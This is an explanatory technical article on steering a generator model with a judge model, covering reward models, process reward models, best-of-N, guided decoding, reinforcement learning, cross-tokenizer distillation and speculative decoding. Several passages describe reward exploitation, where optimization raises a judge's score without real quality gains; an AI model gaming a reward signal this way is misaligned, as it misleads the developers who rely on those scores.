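# Steering One Language Model with Another Model's Judgments

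## What it means for one model to steer another

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software samples one at random according to these probabilities. As a result, the same model can answer a question well on one attempt and badly on the next. Developers often use a second model to read what the first has written and judge its quality with a score or a verdict. They use that judgment to choose among finished answers, to steer an answer while it is still incomplete, or to retrain the first model to write higher-scoring text.

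The model that writes is the generator, and the model that scores is the judge. Researchers also call the generator the policy, the solver or the student, and many call the judge a verifier. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of methods that learn from rewards, describes them all with one scheme. A language model produces an output, a reward model evaluates it, and a strategy uses the evaluation to change either the output or the language model's parameters. The generator and the judge need not share anything in this scheme, and they may come from rival companies and have been trained on quite different text.

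### Kinds of judge

A reward model is a judge that developers train to return a number for a prompt and a response. They usually start from an existing language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the last token into a single score, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a mark from a person or another model showing which is better. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard formula, which converts two scores into a predicted probability that response A beats response B:

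$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *r* is the reward model's score. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that A is preferred is about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Training therefore determines how answers to the same prompt compare, but does little to establish whether a 2 on one prompt is better than a 1 on another.

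For mathematics and code, where answers are right or wrong, developers can train an outcome reward model on correctness labels instead of preferences. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. Each step in its training data is labeled, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect, and a line break or special marker shows where the step ends. Developers must also choose how to combine the step scores. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compare three rules, which take the lowest score, the last score or the average. A solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 gets 0.2 under the first rule and 0.9 under the second.

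An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to judge whether, or how far, an answer is good. It needs no special training. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed the method for evaluating chatbots and reported that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. The judge can grade one answer or choose the better of two. Its prompt can also include a correct answer for comparison, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for factual tasks where the judge's knowledge may be unreliable. A judge without a correct answer is reference-free and can use only the question, the answer being judged and what it already knows.

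These kinds overlap. Some developers train a language model specifically to write an assessment and then a verdict, and call the result a generative reward model. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) treats it as a third type beside prompted judges and single-score reward models. The paper is also an example of how freely people now mix models, since its experiments train one generator, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on preferences from several sources, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and two independent reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM.

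### From light pressure to heavy

Best-of-N is the least invasive common way to use a judge. The generator writes N responses, and the software keeps the one the judge scores highest. The generator does not change, and it could have written any of the candidates without the judge. In a close variant, the generator keeps writing responses until the judge accepts one.

Beam search uses the judge earlier, on partial solutions. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, the generator might write 16 alternative first steps, and the search keeps the four that a PRM scores highest. The generator then writes four continuations of each, for 16 again, and this repeats until the solutions are complete. A variant, diverse verifier tree search, divides the candidates into groups and searches each one independently, so that continuations of one high-scoring first step cannot displace all the others. In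 either version, an early scoring error does more harm than in best-of-N, because the search never finishes a branch it has dropped.

Guided decoding can go down to the single token. Before each draw, the software combines the judge's scores for the likely next tokens with the generator's own probabilities, and so tilts the choice. An answer of several hundred tokens gives the judge several hundred chances to interfere, nearly all of them on unfinished sentences. (Speculative decoding, in which a large target model checks tokens that a small draft model proposes, works at the same fine grain, though its usual purpose is speed.)

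Unlike these methods, reinforcement learning changes the generator's parameters. The generator answers a batch of prompts, the judge scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more probable and those in low-scoring answers less probable. After many rounds, the judge's preferences are built into the generator and still affect its answers when the judge is removed.

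Most experiments in this field use one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an additional model, the value function, to predict the remaining reward at each token, and reinforces tokens that turn out better than predicted. It also clips its updates, which means it stops pushing a token's probability on a given batch once that probability has moved a set proportion in the desired direction.

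*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works without the value function. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 in the original experiments, then subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers score 1 and the other two score 0, the answers that scored 1 get +1 and the others get −1.

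Both algorithms usually include a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The trainers keep a frozen copy of the generator, normally from just before reinforcement learning began, as a reference. In PPO the reward at each token then becomes

$$r_t = r_{\text{judge}} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{token})}$$

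where π is the probability that each version of the generator gives to the token and β sets the strength of the penalty. A token that the trained generator favours far more than the frozen copy does must earn a correspondingly higher score to be worth writing. GRPO puts the penalty directly into the training objective instead of the reward. The purpose is the same in both, to limit exploitation, a rise in the judge's score that comes from optimizing against it and that a trusted measure of quality does not share.

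Reinforcement learning changes the generator, so it needs a penalty that keeps the generator close to its starting point. Best-of-N leaves the generator unchanged and mostly does without one. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that as training proceeds, the generator's text moves further from the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate. The ordering from light to heavy is only rough, because choosing the best of ten thousand samples can exploit a judge's weaknesses more than a short training run with a strong penalty.

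### Counting a judge's errors

To measure a judge's accuracy, researchers need a gold label, which is a trusted verdict on whether an answer is correct that isn't used to produce the judge's score. Suppose a generator answers one math problem ten times, and the judge accepts any answer it scores at 0.5 or higher.

| Answer | Judge's score | Verdict | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | accept | wrong |
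| B | 0.90 | accept | right |
| C | 0.85 | accept | right |
| D | 0.75 | accept | right |
| E | 0.65 | accept | wrong |
| F | 0.55 | accept | right |
| G | 0.40 | reject | right |
| H | 0.30 | reject | wrong |
| I | 0.20 | reject | wrong |
| J | 0.10 | reject | wrong |

The judge accepts four of the five right answers, so its true-positive rate is 80% and its false-negative rate is 20%. It also accepts two of the five wrong answers, so its false-positive rate is 40%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, here four out of six, or 67%.

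If a user resamples until the judge accepts an answer, the probability that the accepted answer is right is the judge's precision. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, therefore define a judge's "verifier gain" as its precision minus the generator's unaided accuracy, which in the table is 67% minus 50%, or 17 points. Unlike the two error rates, precision depends heavily on the generator. If the generator is right only 10% of the time, the same judge, which accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, has a precision of about 18%, because most of the answers it judges are now wrong.

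The last measure, AUC, does not depend on the 0.5 cut-off. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table contains 25 such pairs, and the right answer scores higher in 18 of them, so the AUC is 0.72. Random scoring would average 0.5, and a perfect judge would get 1.

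Yet best-of-10 with this judge returns answer A, which is wrong. AUC averages over the whole ranking, while best-of-N uses only the top, so a judge can be decent on average and still give very high scores to one kind of wrong answer. The more samples the generator draws, the more likely it is to produce an answer of that kind.

Judges differ in which errors they make more often. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable verifiers, cites an LLM judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It also cites a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The second test used artificially corrupted solutions as its wrong answers. These may be easier to spot than a generator's natural mistakes, so the two rates of accepting wrong answers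 are not directly comparable.

### Why the two models differ

The most obvious reason to reuse an existing judge is cost. A judge trained on a generator's own outputs tends to score that generator more accurately, but Liu and colleagues note that training a new PRM for every generator is expensive. In their experiments, they guided Qwen generators with several existing PRMs, including RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, a Llama model trained on solutions written by a Mistral model. Ready-made reward models are also plentiful. Malik and colleagues evaluated more than a hundred, and a public ranking makes it easy to pick one with a high score.

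Some generators are closed, so customers can use them only through a company's interface. These customers cannot retrain the generator or attach a scoring layer to it, but they can still collect several answers and have another model rank them. Wu says more generally that methods without training suit cases where fine-tuning is impossible or too costly.

Some people deliberately use a different model as the judge, to get an independent check. Lu and colleagues found that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, a bias that makes them worse judges. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also warns that a final evaluation is circular if its judge comes from the same family as the judge that supplied the training reward.

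The two models can differ in several ways, and one difference does not imply the others. They may have different tokenizers, the rules for cutting text into tokens, so that one reads "unhelpful" as two pieces and the other as three. This matters mainly when the judge has to score individual tokens rather than finished text. Malik and colleagues used only reward models with the generator's tokenizer in their PPO experiments because anything else was "complicated to implement". The judge may also have trained on text unlike the generator's. Researchers call data on-policy when they come from the current generator, and a PRM trained on another model's solutions may misjudge solutions written in the current generator's style.

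If the generator and the judge have learned the same misconception, the judge will accept the errors that result from it, even if the two models seem different. The judge may also have less knowledge or ability than the generator, and so be unable to determine whether a hard answer is right.

Models can be related by family or by lineage. A family is a series that one developer releases together, such as Llama 3 or Qwen2.5, though Lu and colleagues treat the base and post-trained versions as separate families. A lineage is the chain of checkpoints, or saved versions, from which a model was trained. For example, Tülu 3 8B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the base model Llama 3.1 8B, which had learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. The two models share a lineage up to that base model and were trained separately after it.

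In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used a reward model to select good responses, fine-tuned the base model on them together with other data, and then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate judge. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) also used fine-tuning and DPO, but on their own data, and added a last stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded only answers whose correctness they could verify. The two models scored almost the same on the MATH benchmark, with 43.7 for Tülu and 42.5 for Llama. On a set of safety tests, Tülu scored 85.5 and Llama scored 75.2.

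Models in the same family can also have different lineages. Tülu 3 8B and Tülu 3 70B, for example, were trained from different base models. Judges have lineages too, since a reward model starts from an existing checkpoint. When Malik and colleagues built reward models from Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, abilities those starting models had gained in post-training appeared to carry over into the reward models' scores.

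## Guiding each token when the two models split text differently

Most methods that let a judge influence single tokens, where a difference in tokenizer matters most, share one rule. The probability of the next token is proportional to the generator's probability for it, multiplied by the judge's contribution raised to a weight:

$$p(v \mid x, y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{gen}}(v \mid x, y)\,\cdot\,\left(e^{\,s(v)}\right)^{\beta}$$

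Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the text so far, *v* is a candidate for the next token, *s(v)* is the judge's score for *v*, and β is the weight. When β is zero, the generator writes as it would alone. In practice, the software produces the same effect by adding β·*s(v)* to the generator's logit for *v*, the raw number that the model converts into a probability.

Suppose the generator gives "kind" a probability of 0.2 and "rude" 0.4, and the judge scores them 0.9 and 0.7. With β at 10, the 0.2 difference in scores multiplies the odds of "kind" against "rude" by e², or about 7.4, so "kind" goes from half as likely as "rude" to about 3.7 times as likely. With β at 100, a difference of only 0.02 has the same effect. Strong guidance amplifies small errors in the judge's scores, and a tokenizer mismatch can cause such errors.

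### Where the judge's score comes from

In *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, Deng and Raffel (2023) have the judge score each candidate separately. The software takes the generator's most probable next tokens, typically 20, and appends each one separately to the text so far. The judge then gives each extended text a score between 0 and 1. For their judge, they trained GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, on two million comments that people had rated for toxicity. They used it to guide GPT-2 Large, sampled 25 continuations of each prompt and recorded the toxicity of the worst one. With β at 100, the average of these worst scores fell from 0.384 to 0.148. Scoring 20 candidates per token more than tripled the computation needed to run GPT-2 Large, but added only about 3% for LLaMA 65B, a far larger generator.

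*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced controlled decoding, which uses a learned value for each prefix, the part of the response generated so far. The value is the average reward the finished response would earn if the generator continued alone. If 70% of the continuations from a prefix would earn 1 and the rest 0, its value is 0.7. Mudgal and colleagues proved that using this value in the rule above gives the best possible trade-off, at each token, between expected reward and distance from the generator's own distribution.

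The prefix scorer was trained in two ways. In the first, the generator writes complete responses, and every prefix of a response gets that response's final reward as its target. In the second, the target for a prefix is the average of the scorer's current values for all possible next tokens, weighted by the generator's probabilities. The second method can use responses collected earlier from any source, but it needs the generator's probability for every token in the vocabulary.

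A judge can also return scores for the whole vocabulary at once, as a language model does with probabilities. This takes one pass of the judge per generated token instead of one per candidate. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, show that such a judge can represent only a limited number of independent patterns of scores, because it computes every score from one internal vector. It could fail, for example, on a long list of permitted and forbidden pairs of first and last names, where the right score for each last name depends on the first name. On detoxification and sentiment control, their faster judge still performed about as well as the one that scores candidates separately.

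### Why the rule needs a shared vocabulary

All these methods need the judge's score *s(v)* for a token *v* from the generator's vocabulary. A judge that scores its whole vocabulary at once returns one number for each token in that vocabulary, and the same position in the generator's vocabulary usually holds unrelated text. The software can match tokens by their text instead, but tokens that only the generator has still get no score.

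A judge that reads extended texts can accept any candidate, because the software can convert it to plain text and split it again with the judge's tokenizer. But a candidate can end partway through one of the judge's tokens. Suppose the generator writes "Scaling" as "Scal" and "ing", while the judge's vocabulary has "Scaling" as a single token. When the candidate is "Scal", the judge's tokenizer has to split it into something like "Sc" and "al", a sequence the judge may rarely have seen in training. When the generator adds "ing" at the next step, the familiar token "Scaling" replaces those fragments. The score can jump even though the word continued in the obvious way. The change in tokens also invalidates the stored computations that let the judge avoid rereading the whole text at each step.

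Deng and Raffel suspected that a tokenizer mismatch had weakened their results on LLaMA, which splits text differently from their GPT-2 judge. With the same judge and the same weight of 100, the toxicity measure fell by about a third for LLaMA 65B, from 0.337 to 0.232, compared with three fifths for GPT-2 Large. The drop was nearly the same for the smallest LLaMA they tried, at 7B, so the generator's size probably doesn't explain the gap. But LLaMA differs from GPT-2 in many ways besides its tokenizer, and no experiment in the paper changes the tokenizer alone. A heavier weight reduced the toxicity measure for LLaMA 65B to 0.133 but made the text worse. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts it, rose from 10.4 to 28.6. Deng and Raffel recommend choosing a small model from the generator's own family as the judge.

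Best-of-N avoids this problem because the judge receives finished text, splits it with its own tokenizer, and returns one score for the complete response. Nobody needs to match that score to particular tokens from the generator. The same is true of reinforcement learning with a single reward per response, so the math didn't require Malik and colleagues to restrict their PPO experiments to reward models with the generator's tokenizer, though doing so saved them engineering work.

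Between these extremes, Mudgal and colleagues also tested guidance in blocks. The generator writes several alternative continuations of, for example, 32 tokens, the prefix scorer picks one, and the process repeats. If the tokenizers differ, an awkward cut can occur only at the end of a block. Blocks also worked better for reasons unrelated to tokenizers. When the reward was simply the length of the response, choosing among six blocks at a time gave about the same result as best-of-50. Guidance by block substantially improved helpfulness and harmlessness, while guidance at every token improved them little. Longer blocks generally gave a better trade-off than shorter ones. The prefix scorer also performed as well with larger generators than the one it was trained for, without retraining. But all of these were PaLM 2 models from Google, so the result is weak evidence about a judge from another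 family.

Passing plain text between models doesn't guarantee good guidance either. *ThinkFuse* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a 4B-parameter Qwen model exchanges segments of reasoning with Ministral, a 3B model from a different family. Ministral generates an alternative segment only when Qwen's uncertainty rises above its recent level, and the method keeps whichever segment is less surprising under Qwen's predictions. This pair scored 90.0% on MATH-500, compared with 89.0% for Qwen alone. Cool-Fusion, an older method that combines the two models at every segment, scored 31.0% with the same pair, slightly below the 32.5% for Ministral alone.

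### Mapping scores from one set of tokens to another

Some training methods need a score for every token in a finished response from the generator. The score usually comes from the judge's log-probability, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the judge assigns to that token at that point in the response. A log-probability of −0.1 corresponds to about 90%, and −2.0 to about 14%. In on-policy distillation, the generator (the student) writes the responses, and training moves its token probabilities toward those of the judge (the teacher). Other methods use the judge's log-probabilities as rewards for reinforcement learning. When the two models have different tokenizers, both kinds of method have to transfer scores from the judge's tokens to the generator's.

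The software first decodes the generator's tokens into plain text and encodes that text with the judge's tokenizer. It also puts the prompt in the format the judge was trained on, including the judge's own markers for the user's and assistant's turns. The judge can then assign a log-probability to each of its own tokens. If a single score for the response is enough, the software can add up or average these log-probabilities without going back to the generator's tokens.

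For scores on individual tokens, the software next looks for shared boundaries, the places where both tokenizers cut the text. *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The tokens between two neighbouring shared boundaries form a group, in which one or more generator tokens spell the same piece of text as one or more judge tokens. Most groups contain one token from each model and need no further treatment. The word "Scaling" can produce a group with several tokens from at least one of the models.

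Suppose first that the generator has "Scaling" as one token, while the judge splits it into "Scal" and "ing", with log-probabilities of −2.0 and −0.1. Probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their logarithms add, and the generator's token gets a score of −2.1. Averaging the two scores would give −1.05, but the result would then depend on how finely the judge's tokenizer split the word.

Now reverse the tokenizers. The judge has one token, at −2.1, and the generator has two. The total for the group is still −2.1, but nothing in that number shows how much belongs to "Scal" and how much to "ing". One solution is to divide it by character overlap:

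$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_{s} \frac{\text{characters shared by } s \text{ and } t}{\text{characters in } s}\;\log \pi_{\text{judge}}(s)$$

Here *t* is a generator token and *s* runs over the judge tokens that overlap it. "Scal" has four of the seven characters and gets −1.2, and "ing" has three and gets −0.9. The alternative is to score only the tokens that match exactly.

| Method | Generator has "Scaling", judge has "Scal" + "ing" | Generator has "Scal" + "ing", judge has "Scaling" |
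|---|---|---|
| Group total | −2.1 for the token | −2.1 for the two tokens together |
| Character overlap | −2.1 for the token | −1.2 and −0.9 |
| Exact matches only | no score | no score for either token |

Character overlap also handles tokens that straddle each other's boundaries. If the generator splits "unhappiness" after "un" and the judge splits it after "unhappi", two sevenths of the judge's score for "unhappi" go to "un" and five sevenths go to "happiness", which also gets the whole score for "ness". The shares always add up to the judge's total for the word.

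### Dividing the score or dropping the token

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, divide scores in this way. They reward each generator token with the judge's log-probability, so training reinforces text to which the judge assigns high probability. They argue that dividing scores preserves the judge's total for the response however the two tokenizers split the text. Three months later, He, Lei and colleagues (2026), in the distillation paper *SimpleOPD*, rejected both dividing and merging. They argue that there is no unique way to divide one teacher token's log-probability among several student tokens, or to merge several teacher tokens' log-probabilities into one. They give a student token a teacher score only if it starts and ends at the same characters as a teacher token. Other student tokens get the student's own log-probability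 instead, so the difference between teacher and student is zero and the token gets no training signal from the teacher.

The objection is much stronger against dividing scores than against merging them. The sum of −2.0 and −0.1 is the judge's log-probability for writing "Scal" and then "ing". The word itself is slightly more probable, because the judge could also have produced it from other pieces. Dividing −2.1 between the two tokens by length, however, is a guess. A judge that did have both tokens gave −2.0 to "Scal" and −0.1 to "ing", because "ing" is easy to predict after "Scal". Character overlap would instead give "ing" a score of −0.9.

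The judge's full distribution is a better guide than the length of the pieces. If all the judge's tokens that begin with "Scal" have a combined probability of 13.5%, and "Scaling" alone has 12.2%, then "Scal" should get about −2.0 and "ing" the remaining −0.1. Hou and colleagues describe byte-prefix marginalization, which applies this idea by using shared beginnings to map the teacher's probability onto the student's tokens. Its developers found that scores on tokens containing only spaces could make training collapse, so they had to exclude those tokens. Gorbett and Shirazi also leave out whitespace tokens.

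A wrong division of the score among tokens affects Gorbett and Shirazi's training even when the total is correct. They use GRPO but compare scores position by position rather than across whole responses, so the 40th token of one response is compared with the 40th token of seven others. Moving part of a penalty from one token to its neighbour can therefore change which tokens the training reinforces. Their mathematical justification shows that the reward pulls the generator toward the judge's distribution, but they acknowledge that it is exact only for the whole-response score and call the token-level version a heuristic.

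The heuristic produced better models. Gorbett and Shirazi trained small generators on 5,000 prompts with a frozen Gemma model as the judge, then had two LLM judges compare the answers with those of the untrained versions. Qwen2.5-0.5B won 71.4% of comparisons, counting ties as half, and Llama-3.2-1B won 55.0%. Some of the gain may have little to do with the judge's knowledge, because in a separate test on the same Qwen model, a judge with random weights still produced a win rate of 55.8%, compared with 70.0% for the best real judge. Gorbett and Shirazi didn't compare character overlap with the whole-response score or with exact matching, so the results support using the judge's log-probability as a reward but don't show whether dividing it among tokens helped.

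He and colleagues also report large gains, using SU-01, a mathematical reasoning model based on Qwen3, as the teacher. On ProofBench, a test of written mathematical proofs, the student Intern-S2-Preview rose from 21.7 to 44.5 despite having a different tokenizer from the teacher. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which shares the teacher's tokenizer, improved by almost the same amount, from 13.8 to 36.5. When trained on shorter responses, Intern-S2-Preview did about as well with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a teacher from another developer, as with SU-01.

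The gains were smaller for two students from other families. GLM-4.7-Flash rose from 30.8 to 39.7 on ProofBench and also improved on AnswerBench, a set of problems with checkable answers. Gemma-4-26B-A4B rose from 25.5 to 34.2 on ProofBench but fell from 68.8 to 67.5 on AnswerBench. Gemma's tokenizer differs more from the teacher's than GLM's does, which He and colleagues suggest made the transfer harder. This explanation is plausible but weakly supported, since they tested only one model of each kind. The researchers also trained these two students on shorter responses and with a stronger KL penalty than the others, which could partly explain the smaller gains.

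Response length was also an obstacle in these experiments, along with the tokenizers. SU-01 can reason for more than 100,000 tokens, and its scores made the students less likely to end their answers. Under plain distillation, responses grew until many hit the length limit. He and colleagues had to remove the teacher's influence on the markers that end the reasoning and the response, and add a KL penalty toward the original student. They did not test character overlap as an alternative in their main experiments, so neither paper settles the disagreement.

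### Coverage against reliability

Hou and colleagues come closer in an October 2026 study of how much exact matching loses and whether recovering it is worthwhile. They trained three students on mathematics and code, using teachers from other model families. Of all the distinct tokens in a teacher's and student's combined vocabularies, between 39% and 65% appeared in both. Yet in the text the students wrote, between 86% and 97% of the tokens matched exactly. The pair with the lowest vocabulary overlap, a Granite teacher and a Phi student, had the highest rate of matches.

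The two figures differ because a vocabulary count gives every entry equal weight, while a few common tokens make up most of a text. The overlap is also high when it includes tokens that the models assigned probability to but did not write. At matching positions before training, the teachers gave on average more than 99.6% of their probability to tokens in both vocabularies.

To use the rest of the text, Hou and colleagues added a penalty for groups that did not match one to one. It squares the difference between the student's and teacher's total log-probabilities for the group. They tried six strengths of this penalty on each of the three pairs, and all 18 runs ended with accuracy 0.27 to 1.2 percentage points lower than training on exact matches alone. The penalty pushed the student's parameters in a direction nearly unrelated to that of the exact matches, and in one pair the two directions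 were initially opposed. The penalty's push also grew relative to that of the exact matches as training went on.

Exact matching also beat four existing methods for distilling between different tokenizers. One of them, universal logit distillation, sorts each model's probabilities and compares them by rank, ignoring which tokens they belong to. Another, SimCT, keeps token identities and adds multi-token units that both models can spell. When a Qwen model taught a Llama model, the student's average accuracy rose from 27.0% to 29.1% with universal logit distillation, 31.6% with SimCT and 32.9% with exact matching. This conflicts with an earlier report by SimCT's developers that their extra units improved on training with the shared vocabulary alone.

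These results favour He and colleagues' practice of dropping unmatched tokens, though they don't directly test Gorbett and Shirazi's division. Hou and colleagues compared totals for whole groups, which need no division, and the totals still did harm when combined with a squared penalty. The penalty may have caused that harm as much as the scores did. Dropping tokens also lost little information here because so few failed to match. It could lose more in languages or kinds of text that the two tokenizers split very differently, which none of the three papers measures.

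### Gradient guidance with half the vocabulary missing

Diffusion language models are a harder test. They start with a response made entirely of blanks and fill in several at a time, in no fixed order. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) guides such a model with a reward model's gradient, which gives the change in probabilities at each blank that would raise the score. Unlike the rule at the start of this section, which compares finished candidates, the gradient gives a direction for all the blanks together.

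To compute a gradient, the software has to give the reward model an input that varies smoothly. A language model represents each token as an embedding, a long list of numbers. At each blank, the software can average the reward model's embeddings for all possible tokens, weighted by the generator's probabilities. But this average may not resemble any real token's embedding, and the reward model wasn't trained on such inputs. Using one sampled token instead avoids this problem but makes the gradient less accurate. Tejaswi and colleagues' method, EntRGi, combines the two, relying more on the average when the generator's probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens and more on the sampled token when they are spread across many.

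Both ingredients need an embedding in the reward model for every token in the generator's vocabulary. If the reward model lacks a token, Tejaswi and colleagues use a list of zeros as its embedding. The reward model then receives a weakened or empty signal at that position, and the gradient neither favors nor disfavors the missing token.

The researchers tested this on the diffusion model LLaDA-8B-Instruct with two reward models, one built on Llama (45% mismatch) and one built on Qwen (55% mismatch). They generated four responses per prompt and recorded the highest reward. On prompts from RewardBench 2, gradient guidance raised this best-of-4 reward from 5.34 to 6.40 with the Llama-based reward model and from 1.77 to 2.80 with the Qwen-based one. Guidance also produced higher rewards on the other two sets of prompts.

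The percentages probably overstate the difficulty, because they count vocabulary entries. If LLaDA's text resembles that of Hou and colleagues' students, far fewer than half of the tokens it writes would lack a counterpart. A more serious limitation is that the reported rewards come from the same reward model that supplied the gradient. The guidance still raised that model's score despite the mismatch, but this is not independent evidence that the responses were better. In their experiments with matching tokenizers, Tejaswi and colleagues did use a separate LLM judge, which rated the guided responses slightly higher than best-of-4. Its ratings collapsed when they took more than four gradient steps at each stage of filling in blanks, which suggests that the extra steps exploited flaws in the reward model.

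### Scores for unfinished text

Token-level guidance can fail even when the two models have identical tokenizers, because it requires the reward model to score unfinished responses. Developers usually train reward models only on comparisons of complete responses. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that this training does not determine the scores of unfinished ones. Two reward models could give the same score to every complete response, and so fit the data equally well, while scoring unfinished responses entirely differently.

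In their example, a reward model returns zero for every prefix and gives the correct score only when the last token arrives. It ranks complete responses perfectly but is useless as a guide, because adding zero to every candidate leaves the generator's probabilities unchanged until the end. A reward model that gave prefixes arbitrary scores could do worse, by favouring some of them for no good reason.

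The theorem shows what the training permits, but real reward models may score prefixes better than that, since they start from language models trained on a great deal of text and may apply some of what they learn about complete responses to prefixes. The experiments suggest that these prefix scores are informative but poor. Rashid and colleagues compared ARGS, an existing method that guides with an ordinary reward model, with their own method, PARGS, which also trains the reward model on prefixes. In PARGS, each prefix inherits the label of its full response, so the first ten tokens of a preferred response count as better than the first ten tokens of the rejected one. These labels are noisy, since a preferred response can begin badly, but with enough data the score reflects how likely a prefix is to lead to a preferred response.

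On summaries of Reddit posts, unguided text had an average score of −0.11 from a separate reward model, compared with 1.57 for ARGS, 2.36 for PARGS, 2.2 for best-of-10 and 2.41 for PPO. On dialogue, PARGS scored only slightly above ARGS and well below best-of-10. When GPT-4 compared the dialogue responses directly, it preferred PARGS to best-of-10 in 36% of cases and judged 11% to be ties.

In those experiments the generator and the reward model had different tokenizers, so both faults could have contributed. Rashid and colleagues separated them in a smaller test on English-to-German translation, where both models started from Gemma-2b and so split text the same way. BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, was 31.7 without guidance, 29.4 with ARGS and 33.2 with PARGS. The ordinary reward model in ARGS thus appeared to make the translations worse even with matching tokenizers.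 The margins of error were about 3.5 points each, so the ordering fits the theory but is far from conclusive.

Training on prefixes does not make guided decoding equivalent to reinforcement learning. Rashid and colleagues show that their rule is a ratio of two policies, one optimized for prefixes of the current length and the other for prefixes one token shorter. Reinforcement learning on complete responses would produce a single policy, and matching it would require summing over every possible continuation, the number of which grows exponentially with length.

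The other methods handle this fault differently. Deng and Raffel trained their judge to predict the final rating from every prefix, with more weight on longer ones. In controlled decoding, the value is by definition a score for unfinished text. Rashid and colleagues argue that developers have to retrain it for each new generator, because it predicts what one particular generator will write next. Mudgal and colleagues, however, found that theirs transferred to other PaLM 2 models unchanged. PRMs also learn from partial solutions, though they can still misjudge steps in an unfamiliar style. Best-of-N again avoids the problem, because it uses the reward model to score only complete responses.

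## What speculative decoding shows about mismatched models

Guided decoding lets a judge's scores change the odds of every token, so errors in the scores change the text. Speculative decoding also applies a second model to every token, but in its standard form, differences between the two models don't affect the text. It is meant to make generation faster. A large model writes slowly mainly because the hardware has to read billions of parameters from memory for each new token, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Checking several tokens in one pass therefore takes little more time than producing one. So a small, fast draft model, acting as the generator, writes a few tokens ahead, and the large target model, acting as the judge, checks them together.

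### The acceptance rule

Suppose the draft model writes five tokens, and the software records the probability *q* that it gave to each. One pass of the target model then yields its own probabilities *p* for all five positions and for the one after them. Working from left to right, the software accepts each draft token with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(\text{token})}{q(\text{token})}\right)$$

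The software always accepts a drafted token if the target model assigns it at least as high a probability as the draft model does. At the first rejection, the software discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the positive part of *p* − *q*, rescaled to add up to 1. If it accepts all five tokens, it draws a sixth from the target's probabilities. Each pass of the target model thus produces one to six tokens.

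Now suppose only three words can come next, and the draft model overuses one of them.

| Word | Target *p* | Draft *q* | Chance of acceptance | Proposed and accepted | Added by redraw | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| big | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| large | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3/7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| huge | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The draft model proposes "large" 70% of the time, and the software rejects four sevenths of those proposals. It rejects no others, so the acceptance rate is 0.6. The difference *p* − *q* is positive only for "big", so every replacement is "big", and the output has exactly the target model's probabilities.

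The same argument works for any two distributions. The draft model proposes a token with probability *q*, and the software accepts it with probability min(1, *p*/*q*), so the token enters the text this way with probability min(*p*, *q*). The shortfall from *p* is the positive part of *p* − *q*. Added up over all tokens, the shortfalls equal the chance of a rejection, so the redraw makes up each one exactly. If α is the acceptance rate, the sum of min(*p*, *q*) over all tokens, then

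$$\min(p,q) + (1-\alpha)\cdot\frac{\max(0,\,p-q)}{1-\alpha} = p$$

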